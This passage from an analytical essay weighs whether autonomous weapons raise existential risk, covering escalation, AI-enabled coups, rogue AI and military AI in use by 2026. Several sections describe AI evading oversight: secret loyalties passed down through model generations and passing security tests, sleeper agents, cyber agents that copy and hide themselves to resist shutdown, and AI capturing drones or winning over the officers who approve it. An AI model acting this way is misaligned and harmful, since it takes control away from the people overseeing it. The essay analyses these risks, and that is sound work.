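Scharre expects armed forces to be very conservative about using AI for such warnings. Nuclear command also has to meet two conflicting requirements, that the weapons always work when a leader authorises them and that they never work otherwise. Automation might make a response more certain but also make a mistaken one more likely.

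Autonomous weapons could affect nuclear risk in two ways. Armed forces that trust machines to choose targets might also trust them to recognise an attack, which would weaken the promise of human control over nuclear launches without formally breaking it. Even if all nine nuclear states kept AI well away from their nuclear weapons, the drones in the strait could still start a conventional war between two of them. The second possibility depends much more directly on autonomous weapons, and a promise about nuclear launches would not prevent it.

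### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Replacing people with machines could also calm a crisis, because a government may not feel it has to avenge a drone. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this "remote-controlled restraint". He asked groups of national-security professionals how they would respond if somebody shot down an American military aircraft. He chose at random which groups were told that the aircraft was a drone and which were told that it had a crew, and kept everything else the same.

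According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, every team that had lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, while none of the teams that had lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg also checked his findings with a survey experiment.

An incident on June 20, 2019 fits the pattern. Iran, whose relations with the United States were already bad, shot down an expensive American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and no wider war followed. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) attributes this mainly to the aircraft being a drone. That may be right, though nobody can know what Washington would have done if Iran had killed a crew.

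But Lin-Greenberg also thinks drones make confrontations easier to start, because leaders risk less by sending them. He expects more conflicts, most of them less intense. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his 2025 book, which describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". Sending a drone is a more serious step than protesting but a less serious one than risking a pilot.

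Whether drones cause more wars overall then depends on two numbers:

expected wars = number of incidents × chance that an incident becomes a war

Suppose that without drones there would be 10 incidents in a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a war. That gives 0.1 expected wars. If drones tripled the number of incidents but cut the chance of war from each to 0.2 per cent, the expected number of wars would fall to 0.06. If they tripled the number of incidents but only halved the chance, the expected number would rise to 0.15. These figures are invented. Lin-Greenberg's experiment suggests that the chance per incident could fall a lot, but it doesn't measure how many more incidents there would be.

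Lin-Greenberg's war game also tested remotely piloted drones, and its players had time to think. Restraint requires somebody to look at the wreckage and decide that it isn't worth a war. If the shore batteries in the strait had already returned fire, nobody would have had the chance. The results are therefore good evidence about uncrewed aircraft whose commanders control the response, but little evidence about forces that retaliate automatically. The absence of a crew would also matter less if the drones had killed people on the other side.

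### Soldiers' lives against the chance of nuclear war

Some opponents of autonomous weapons compare expected deaths and argue that even a tiny increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh all the soldiers' lives the weapons could save.

Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers, and has probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines fight instead, the N soldiers survive, but the probability of nuclear war becomes Py. The expected deaths are:

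with soldiers: N + Pn × M

with machines: Py × M

Switching to machines therefore changes the expected number of deaths by:

(Py − Pn) × M − N

If this is positive, the machines cause more deaths than they prevent. That happens when they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than N/M. If they save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, N/M is 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. One additional nuclear war in every 20,000 wars of this kind would cancel out the benefit.

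The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether autonomous weapons raise the probability of escalation. If Lin-Greenberg's restraint is the stronger effect, Py is lower than Pn, and the weapons save lives both by replacing soldiers and by making escalation less likely. No experiment could detect a difference of 0.005 percentage points in either direction. The comparison shows that the saving in soldiers' lives isn't enough to settle the matter, and that anyone who relies on it needs to be very confident about how the weapons affect escalation.

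The result also depends on how bad the nuclear war is. If a limited war killed 100,000 people, the probability of nuclear war would have to rise by 50 percentage points to cancel out the same saving, so nearly all the argument's force comes from the largest wars.

A billion deaths would be terrible, but humanity could probably survive and recover from them. The added existential risk is therefore the increase in the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the chance that civilisation would never recover. If the chance of never recovering were 1 in 100, again an invented figure, the rise of 0.005 percentage points would add an existential risk of one in two million for each such war. So autonomous weapons could be expected to kill more people than they save and still add only a small existential risk. For that risk to be large, the weapons would have to make nuclear war much more likely, or the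 war would have to be much harder to recover from than most wars.

To be relevant here, the catastrophe would also have to come from advanced AI. A war would count if it began because general models ran both sides' forces or persuaded both governments to attack, but it would hardly count if it began because simple drones misread a flare.

### Why rulers need soldiers

Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that some of those designed to attack people are weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could use them to kill many. With guns, tanks and aircraft, killing more people generally requires more attackers. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because one person can decide to destroy a city and need little further help to do it. A large enough number of cheap autonomous weapons could be another. They might also be more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb, since they could pick out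 their victims and leave the buildings standing.

Critics answer that defences would improve along with the weapons, and that only a state could produce the weapons in such numbers. These arguments make it seem unlikely that a terrorist group would kill millions, but they are less reassuring if the danger comes from whoever controls the state.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops that worry in detail. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of these people can refuse. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to find officers who will join him rather than report him, and their troops then have to obey orders to fire on fellow citizens. A ruler who ignores an election result has the same problem.

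If robots and drones could replace soldiers completely and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without persuading anyone to fight. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their power if machines could do the strikers' jobs. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

A coup using military robots wouldn't require automating the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop the rest of the armed forces from intervening. A small robot force near the capital might therefore be more dangerous than a much larger one along a border.

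Military robots could be used in a coup even if nobody planned one when buying them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a crisis with a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority if the two conflict. Years later, he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

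Forethought calls this "singular loyalty", and it can be open enough that a parliament could read the robots' instructions and see whom they obey. Forethought also describes "secret loyalties", where an AI appears to serve its official purpose but waits for a chance to help one person or group. Since a company can make many copies of one system, tampering with a single model could compromise a whole army.

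The chief executive of an AI company could introduce such a loyalty without much human help. Suppose AI systems have replaced most of the company's engineers and do whatever he asks. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model helps build the one after it. Eventually the armed forces buy a descendant of these models for their robots. The model passes the military's security tests because it behaves normally until the coup begins.

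Researchers have already done part of this by building "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But making one model behave this way in a demonstration is far easier than passing a loyalty down through several generations of models while outsiders look for it. Still, Forethought thinks such a loyalty could be very hard to detect if a company is well ahead of the people who inspect its work.

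Autonomous weapons matter in both cases, because the loyal AI has to control something that can use force. They matter less to Forethought's third concern, that a few people could have exclusive access to extremely capable AI. That AI might design new weapons in secret, without human workers who could warn anyone, or find a way to seize power through politics and propaganda. It might also hack into robots that the armed forces already own, which would make seizing power easier.

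### When a coup would be an existential catastrophe

Most coups are not existential catastrophes. A dictator may do terrible harm, but dictators die, lose wars or face rebellions, and the country can recover. For a coup to ruin humanity's prospects permanently, the ruler would have to control most of the world, or at least stop outsiders from reversing the damage. That control would also have to last and prevent most of the good that people could otherwise have achieved.

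Forethought argues that advanced AI makes each of these more plausible. If AI progresses very quickly, the leading country could become far stronger than any other, so whoever seized that country might effectively control the rest. The ruler could then use AI to hold on to power indefinitely. Dictators have often lost power because they died without a reliable successor or because their guards changed sides, but an AI system that kept pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death would have neither weakness.

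Suppose that normalising autonomous killing raised the chance of a coup in the leading country by 2 percentage points. If a tenth of such coups led to control of the world, and in half of those cases that control became permanent and ruinous, the added existential risk would be 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented too, but they show how a fairly large effect on coups could mean a much smaller effect on existential risk.

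The evidence for the power-seizure route is thinner than for the war route. Forethought reasons from past coups and from what AI might be able to do. It has no experiment like Payne's, and the AI it has in mind outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. Today's drones also need people to maintain, load and transport them, and those people can refuse too. Autonomous weapons remove the need for a person to approve the target long before they remove the need for this support work.

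Human soldiers aren't always much of a safeguard either, since they have carried out many coups and massacres. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders could be safer than a frightened conscript, and Forethought itself expects considerable pressure to make military AI follow the law. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

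These measures would work best if governments adopted them before they had the robots, because a leader who already commands the robots may be able to undo the measures. The risk of a coup depends mostly on how many people have to agree before the robots will fight. Removing the human operator from each attack reduces that number, but a state could keep it high in other ways, such as by dividing control of its drones among several commands. A state that required human approval for every attack could still give one person the power to approve them all.

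A coup could also end with a misaligned AI in power, because the plotters might use an AI that only pretends to be loyal to them. Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people it had helped. The plotters' robot army would then give the AI the same advantage that Khursheed and Turner fear, and the plotters would already have disarmed most of the people who could have stopped it.

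## The case that autonomous weapons add little to existential risk

Some people who expect AI to threaten humanity think autonomous weapons hardly change that threat, and so do some people who find an AI takeover far-fetched. Their arguments rest on opposite assumptions, so a sceptic can't rely on both. The first group assumes a dangerous AI could easily get hold of force, so it wouldn't need an army's drones. The second assumes force is very hard for an AI to get, which makes a takeover unlikely but also means that giving the AI an army's drones would matter a great deal.

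### An AI that could win anyway

Timothy B. Lee explained in his newsletter, Understanding AI, why he isn't frightened of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One reader objected that if such an AI wanted humanity out of its way, "we have already lost". He compared this to playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who he knew would beat him, though he couldn't say how. If the reader is right, there is little use in arguing about particular weapons.

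An AI without weapons would have other ways to act. Readers of Understanding AI suggested that it could earn money at remote jobs and hire people in cities it couldn't otherwise reach, or break into someone's email and blackmail them. One imagined a rogue AI in an Amazon warehouse shipping drone parts to gullible people and talking them through the assembly by phone.

In the chess comparison, however, Carlsen starts with as many pieces as his opponent. If he had only a king and two pawns, a decent club player would beat him. For existing weapons not to matter, the first AI to attempt a takeover would have to be capable enough to win without them. On the invented scale used earlier, where an AI needs a capability of 60 to win with military access and 80 without it, its capability would have to be above 80.

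That could happen if AI improved so fast that it passed through the range between 60 and 80 before any system tried. Khursheed and Turner would reply that the first misaligned AI to try may be far from superintelligent, and that it may decide to try because it has access to weapons. So this argument depends on how wide the range is and how quickly AI crosses it.

### Weapons that can't plan

Most software inside weapons does one job. A drone might recognise tanks, fly for half an hour and explode. If ten thousand of these drones had the same fault, they might attack ambulances until their batteries ran out. That would be an atrocity, but the drones could not form a plan or recruit an ally, and the people who survived could stop launching them.

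Such a drone may also be hard for a hostile AI to take over. If it has no radio link after launch, the AI has no link to hack during the flight. A remotely piloted drone has to accept orders over a data link, so an AI that captured the link could fly the drone. In this one respect, replacing remotely piloted drones with autonomous ones could make an arsenal safer from a hostile AI.

But the drone receives its software and its description of a tank before launch. An AI that controlled the depot's update server could change what all ten thousand drones attack, however simple their software. The argument therefore holds only if general models are kept out of the systems that program and command weapons, as well as the weapons themselves.

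One reply is that general models, including Anthropic's Claude, are already in military use. According to *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026), the Pentagon announced just before the war with Iran that it would cut ties with Anthropic, which had insisted that nobody use its systems for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Within hours OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, though it claimed to have kept the same limits. A supplier's contract terms are a fairly weak barrier to using a general model in a weapon.

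### Software that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, agree that armed forces could lose control of AI with catastrophic results, but think people are worrying about the wrong weapons. An armed robot needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before it runs out. Its owners can also fit it with an override. They conclude that a single rogue machine is "more like an industrial accident than a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario". They worry instead about software that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks without human involvement.

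To show that such an agent is feasible, Dubber and Lazar used the version of the kill chain that the arms company Lockheed Martin devised for cyberattacks. The attacker studies the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it and uses it to break in. The attacker then installs software to keep access open, sets up a hidden channel for commands and finally carries out the mission, such as stealing data or shutting a system down. They found AI tools or prototypes for every step except the last, where the agent has to decide by itself what to do and when. They thought the remaining work was mainly to join the pieces together and make the planner reliable.

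In their example, a government tells an agent to disrupt another country's election. A planning module assigns other modules to collect public information about the electoral commission, look for weak points in its network and write the code or deceptive email that gets the agent in. The agent then reads the commission's internal documents, learns that the commission prints the electoral rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers and backups the day before printing. The tank-hunting drone has no comparable ability to discover a weakness and time an attack around it.

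Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would build these agents and aim them at essential services. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful form of coercion. An agent could also be a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off. That would appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into fielding agents before testing them properly.

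They rank the agents above armed robots because software can copy itself. They accept that a model running in one data-centre rack is as fragile as a single robot, but if it spread copies around the world, no single raid or severed cable would stop it. It could also split itself into pieces on many machines and keep spare copies of each, so the network could repair itself when defenders found some of them. Defenders might never know whether they had found everything. Vox similarly says of rogue AI in general that stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

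One objection is that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised, especially against an enemy who feeds them false information. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields because network traffic follows published rules. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage without adapting. Another objection is that large models would be too conspicuous when they copied themselves. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations before anyone noticed, and that an agent could limit full copies to powerful, neglected machines. They admit that a model scattered across the internet would run slowly and might be easier to detect, and they expect engineers to need a few more years to solve this.

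Their case for autonomous cyberattacks looks stronger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although that attack doesn't show that an agent could survive a worldwide effort to remove it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also lists cyberattacks and bioweapons as near-term dangers and autonomous drones as an intermediate one. He puts the first two earlier because they depend more on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. But he calls his scores initial intuitions, and he names war as the biggest category of threat, partly because automated systems could miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence.

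Dubber and Lazar also use a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. They borrow a definition of catastrophic risk that includes, at its lower end, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Long blackouts in several countries could easily meet that definition, but humanity would very probably recover from them. The paper is therefore better evidence that cyber agents could cause a disaster than that they could end civilisation.

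Armed robots might still add a lot to the risk even if cyber agents are the greater danger, because an agent that can break into an electricity company might also break into a drone depot. One of Dubber and Lazar's own remedies is to keep manual controls, so that people can run a waterworks by hand when its computers are compromised. An agent with armed drones could attack those people on their way to the waterworks. The drones would eventually run out of ammunition, but the agent might only need enough to stop people from switching it off.

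The comparison also sets one robot against a whole network of software agents, but armed forces buy drones by the thousand. An override switch that physically disconnects the weapon is much better protection than a command sent over the same compromised network. The physicist Max Tegmark told TIME that military guardrails meant to keep life-and-death decisions with people do nothing about cyber vulnerabilities.

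### Lee's argument from the physical world

In Understanding AI, Lee bases his own doubts on the workers, infrastructure and natural resources needed to control the world. He argues that a rogue AI would start with none of them, however intelligent it became. When a reader cited the European conquest of North America as a case of the more intelligent side winning, Lee replied that the Europeans weren't inherently more intelligent but had brought cannons and muskets. He added that without modern tools, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

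Lee then considers an AI that wants to build an army and has a trillion dollars and software equivalent to a million workers. It would need factories. In most of the developed world a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory is for. The AI would also have to recruit skilled human workers, who will work out what they are making, and some will report it. On a deserted Pacific island it would first have to build a port and an airport, which could take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce a lot of rifles, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee expects somebody to notice and stop the project long before it threatens the world.

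He also doesn't think intelligence can do away with physical tests. In a reply on Understanding AI, he writes that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flies. Simulations leave things out, and a supplier may have sent a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader who raised the chess comparison answered that engineers already build new skyscrapers without watching prototypes collapse, and that an AI needs only enough tests to stay ahead of people.

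Lee also doubts that an AI could talk people into helping it, because he argues that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust. I wouldn't put much weight on this argument, because he was writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, and fraudsters have long persuaded strangers by email and telephone.

Someone can accept the physical argument and still expect AI to become highly capable. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdraws most of her earlier scepticism and expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. A large fleet of military robots would, however, give AI systems a lot of that interaction.

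Lee's reassurance depends on people not giving AI control of weapons and other essential infrastructure. He finds it "totally plausible" that an AI in charge of everything could turn against people and cause serious trouble. His solution is to withhold that control rather than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI, but he adds that people may lack the foresight and discipline to withhold it.

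Lee's argument gives the sceptic no reason to be relaxed about autonomous weapons, because every obstacle he describes hinders an AI that is building an army secretly. A defence ministry already has the permits and the airfields. Its workers know they are making weapons and have no reason to report it, and the government that would have shut the factory down is buying the weapons. If the ministry then lets a general model command them, the AI can skip nearly all the steps at which Lee expects people to catch it.

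The case would hold if people kept the authority to launch and direct these weapons out of reach of any general model. Lee's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, argues more broadly that the techniques people use to control human agents should work on AI agents too. A reader replied that isolating an AI works only if it can't hack its way out, and that human approval works only if it can't persuade the people who approve. An AI might persuade them honestly for years, by producing plans, such as target lists, that are so reliably good that officers stop checking them carefully.

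### Autonomous forces as a defence

Autonomous weapons might even reduce existential risk if people used them against a rogue AI, or against a state that was careless with its AI. A country that keeps its AI systems under strict control but has no forces that can fight at machine speed might be defeated by a rival that hands its army to a poorly tested model, or by the model itself. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. It argues that the "Free World" needs a new philosophy of war both to win the race to build such AI and to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face.

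Drones would help against only some of the threats from a rogue AI. They could protect a power station from hijacked robots or destroy a data centre, but they couldn't find copies of a model hidden on computers around the world. The drones would also have to stay under human control. A rogue AI would have strong reason to try to take them over, and might not need to if they ran on another copy of the same misaligned model.

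Suppose a rogue AI would defeat humanity 20 per cent of the time if there were no autonomous force, 10 per cent of the time against a loyal one, and 60 per cent of the time if it captured the force. If q is the chance of capture, then:

chance of defeat with the force = (1 − q) × 10% + q × 60% = 10% + 50% × q

This is below 20 per cent only when q is below 0.2, so with these invented figures, the force makes people safer only if the AI has less than a one-in-five chance of capturing it. Simple drones that take orders only from people, over separate channels, might meet that condition. A force that relies on a general model to coordinate it would fight better against a fast opponent, but would probably be easier to capture.

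Building the force could also provoke the rival into making its own army more autonomous, which would raise the risk the force was meant to reduce. Scharre, who expects competition to push armed forces towards faster machines, told Rodriguez that human control over warfare is "absolutely essential" to safely getting through the transition to more powerful AI. If he is right, a defensive force is worth having only while people can still stop it. The sceptics can add that armed forces learn how to keep control of such weapons by using them, and that they would lose this experience under a ban.

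## Which AI systems find, choose and attack targets in 2026

Whether a hostile AI could use an army's weapons depends on what software the army has put in the weapons and in the command posts that direct them. The sceptics have in mind a drone that can only recognise tanks, while Khursheed and Turner worry about a general model in the command post. Armed forces now use narrow software to steer weapons and recognise targets, and general models to help staff decide what to attack.

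### Software inside the weapon

The most familiar autonomous weapons are missile defences, such as the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot battery. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. When either shoots at the wrong thing, engineers can work out which rule made it fire.

Newer targeting software learns from examples. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images until it can label new ones, without writing the rules it uses. This software can handle scenes much more cluttered than a missile in an empty sky, but ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. Learning from examples instead of following written rules makes a weapon less predictable, but doesn't enable it to plan.

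In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies each small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Some of these drones can now "lock on". The pilot still chooses which soldier or vehicle to attack, but the drone's software then follows the target and steers the drone into it. The software therefore does the last of the tracking and the engagement in the kill chain. *Automating the Kill Chain*, a 2026 blog post on military robotics, describes these drones as not much smarter than a guided missile.

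Russia's Lancet may play a larger part in choosing its targets. According to Kempkey and colleagues, it uses small onboard computers called Nvidia Jetson modules to recognise targets in the final phase of its flight. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as identifying targets independently, but calls its autonomous targeting "reportedly" AI-based. It is unclear how often a Lancet finds its own target and how often it only confirms one an operator has already seen.

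Drones that each need a pilot are hard to use in large numbers. *Automating the Kill Chain* predicts that one person will manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred as the software improves. Some of that software exists. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) describes how CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lets a group of drones find, track, identify and engage targets on their own within preset rules of engagement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Hivemind, made by the American company Shield AI, as deployed software that can coordinate swarms. But neither example shows that a swarm has chosen its own targets in battle.

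Performance in the field has also lagged behind the demonstrations. According to the Brennan Center, American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made many errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. These failures are weak evidence of what the best drones can do today, because they date from 2024 or earlier and developers in Ukraine now improve their designs in months instead of years.

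### Software that proposes targets

Much of the automation happens before anyone launches a weapon. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video for Russian equipment and troops. In 2024 it flagged about 12,000 targets a week, or more than one a minute, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Staff use the flags to see where to look, but they still have to decide whether to attack and with what.

Israel's best-known systems analyze intelligence data. According to Israeli press investigations, Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant, and Gospel proposes buildings to strike. Officers approve the attacks. The Brennan Center reports that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations contributed to Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. An error in a target list can therefore be as deadly as an error in a drone, even though the software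 that makes the list controls no weapon. Each system does only one job, so it would be of little use to an AI that needed a plan.

The American equivalent began in 2017 as Project Maven, which was meant to spare analysts from watching so much drone video. Google supplied the first software but dropped the contract after thousands of employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Klare, Maven then grew to combine government records, news feeds, social media and other data with detailed maps.

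Until recently, all of this software was narrow. A program like Avengers can find a tank in a video, but it can't read a captured letter or suggest which of fifty tanks to destroy first. Staff can ask a general model to do both, and can give it a new task by typing a sentence. That flexibility makes it useful in a headquarters, but it also means that staff can go from using a model to summarise reports to using it for more of the kill chain without anybody designing a new system.

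### General models in American targeting

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models. By early 2026 the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the war with Iran, where Claude ran inside Maven.

Accounts differ on whether the military used Claude in Iran only to identify targets or also to destroy them. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article relaying The Washington Post, says that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the same report but says the AI was used to "detect and destroy" them. If the second version were right, a general-purpose model would already be directing weapons on a large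 scale.

"Identify" is the better-supported word. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, also uses it. In June the Pentagon said its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which reprints a Bloomberg investigation. The Pentagon has an interest in saying so, but none of the three accounts contradicts it. Most likely, Claude helped draw up and rank the list, and people ordered the strikes.

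ARI considers it unclear whether analysts have the capacity to truly assess what the AI recommends. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams (a hypothetical number) had split the targets and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be long enough to notice a school on a recent map, but probably not to redo the intelligence work that put the building on the list.

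After a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This extra automation would add a safeguard without giving the software any authority to attack.

Language models other than Claude are also candidates for this kind of work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two for military command, Defense Llama from Scale AI and ChatBIT from China's armed forces, as demonstrated but not deployed. Their information covers 2019 to 2024, so either could have been deployed since.

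The Pentagon wants to connect such tools. In June its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management, decision support and targeting. He said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, but he didn't say which of the other decisions the agents would make.

### Two demonstrations

The clearest public example of general AI directing weapons comes from the American start-up Scout AI. Its chief executive, Colby Adcock, announced a system named Fury that takes an order in ordinary language and divides the work among AI agents. *Automating the Kill Chain* describes a demonstration in which a commander gave a high-level order and the agents used ground and air robots to find, pinpoint and destroy a vehicle.

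Fury relies on vision-language-action models, which turn images and words into robot movements. It can combine video and sensor data from several robots into one picture of the battlefield. If the commander says "find and destroy the red vehicle", the agents have to decide which robots to send, where to search, and whether an ambiguous vehicle, such as a dusty orange truck, counts as red.

A lawyer might still say that the commander selected the target, which could make Fury a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition even though the agents did all the planning. Fury resembles the earlier hypothetical command post with twenty drones more closely than anything armed forces are known to have used in combat does. But this was a company's own demonstration, and *Automating the Kill Chain* expects Fury to take a long time to become much more than a video for investors.

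Foundation's humanoid robot, Phantom, is at a similarly early stage, although the company says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine. In the footage Duncan describes, Phantom loads a mortar, which does not involve targeting. The founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants to gradually reduce human involvement where a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. For now, Phantom may be more relevant to the coup argument, because loading weapons is part of the support work that people can still refuse to do.

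| System | Status | What the software decides | What a person decides | Kind of software | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Patriot | In service for decades | Which incoming threats to shoot at, in automatic mode | When to use automatic mode | Narrow, fixed rules | Radar and launchers |
| Lock-on drones in Ukraine | In combat | How to follow and hit the target | Which target to attack | Narrow | Radio link to a pilot |
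| Lancet | In combat | Reportedly, which object to hit at the end of the flight | Where to send it | Narrow, learned | Extent unclear |
| Avengers | In use | Which objects in a video to flag | Whether and how to attack | Narrow, learned | Drone video |
| Lavender and Gospel | Used in Gaza | Which people or buildings to propose | Whether to strike | Narrow | Intelligence data |
| Maven with Claude | Used in the Iran war | Which targets to propose and how to rank them | Which strikes to order | Narrow tools and a general model | Classified networks |
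| Fury | Demonstrated | Which robots to send, where to look and how to attack | What to destroy | General | Air and ground robots |
| Phantom | Prototype | How to handle ammunition | What the mortar fires at | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why sources disagree about what is in use

Kempkey and colleagues write that fully autonomous swarms "have not been fielded yet", but cite no source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons are "already deployed worldwide". Both claims could be true.

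Simmons-Edler and colleagues count a system if it meets two criteria. It must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. The machine learning must also contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it. These criteria would include Lavender, even though it has no warhead and officers approve the strikes, but not Israel's Harpy drone, which needs only simple software to follow a radar signal.

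The Pentagon's definition gives the opposite answers because it covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Harpy arguably fits, but Lavender does not because it doesn't attack anything. A lock-on drone counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot has picked the target. It would probably still meet the criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues if its tracking relies on machine learning.

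Some definitions of autonomous weapons exclude nearly every existing weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise one that requires a weapon to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. China proposed similar wording at the UN in 2018. No weapon in the table would meet this definition. Depending on the definition used, someone could look at the same arsenals and conclude that autonomous weapons have existed for decades, that they are spreading now, or that nobody has built one.

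Even with better definitions, secrecy would leave people disagreeing about which weapons choose their own targets. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it attacks, may be able to either wait for approval or attack by itself. The wreckage could look the same in both cases, and the evidence of whether a person chose the target would be in a mission file or a software log. The army that launched the munition might want to hide what the weapon can do, while the manufacturer might want to exaggerate it.

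The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on whether any particular weapon had gone through its review of autonomous systems. The Brennan Center reports that even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are is often hidden from Congress. So the lack of a confirmed autonomous swarm attack is only modest evidence that none has happened. It is stronger evidence against large-scale, routine use, because thousands of attacks would be much harder to conceal.

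### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on remotely operated and crewed vehicles. As described earlier, it mainly requires that weapons leave room for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons.

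Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Army Recognition reports that the update clarified which weapons need the additional senior review. It also created a working group for those reviews. Horowitz told Duncan that more advanced weapons shift the last point of human responsibility but don't eliminate responsibility. An officer who sends a weapon to hunt for launchers in a forest is responsible for that decision, even if nobody approves the attack on each launcher.

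The directive is meant partly to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. In 2012 the Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of causes, which includes human error, software mistakes, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks. In the earlier example of a misaligned planning model, the drones could work perfectly while carrying out faulty orders.

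The White House memorandum NSPM-11, issued on June 5, 2026, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and required the Pentagon to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3. RTVI, relaying The Washington Post, reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September.

In April the Pentagon had already revised a less familiar document, its doctrine for joint targeting, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg reporters saw the new text. A chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop, who initiates each action. It then describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter adds that faster wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous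 systems".

This is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to remove human approval. The same doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Still, the forecast is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon was normalising attacks initiated by AI, since staff use doctrine to plan and train. It shows that the Pentagon was preparing for such attacks while the rule that gets most of the public attention stayed the same.

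The Senate's annual defence bill would tell the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force, Duncan reports. A Senate committee rejected stricter limits. Separate legislative text, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets notification requirements for when the Pentagon waives its rules. ARI wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. That may be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but a person could hardly judge a plan in five seconds.

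### What governments intend to build

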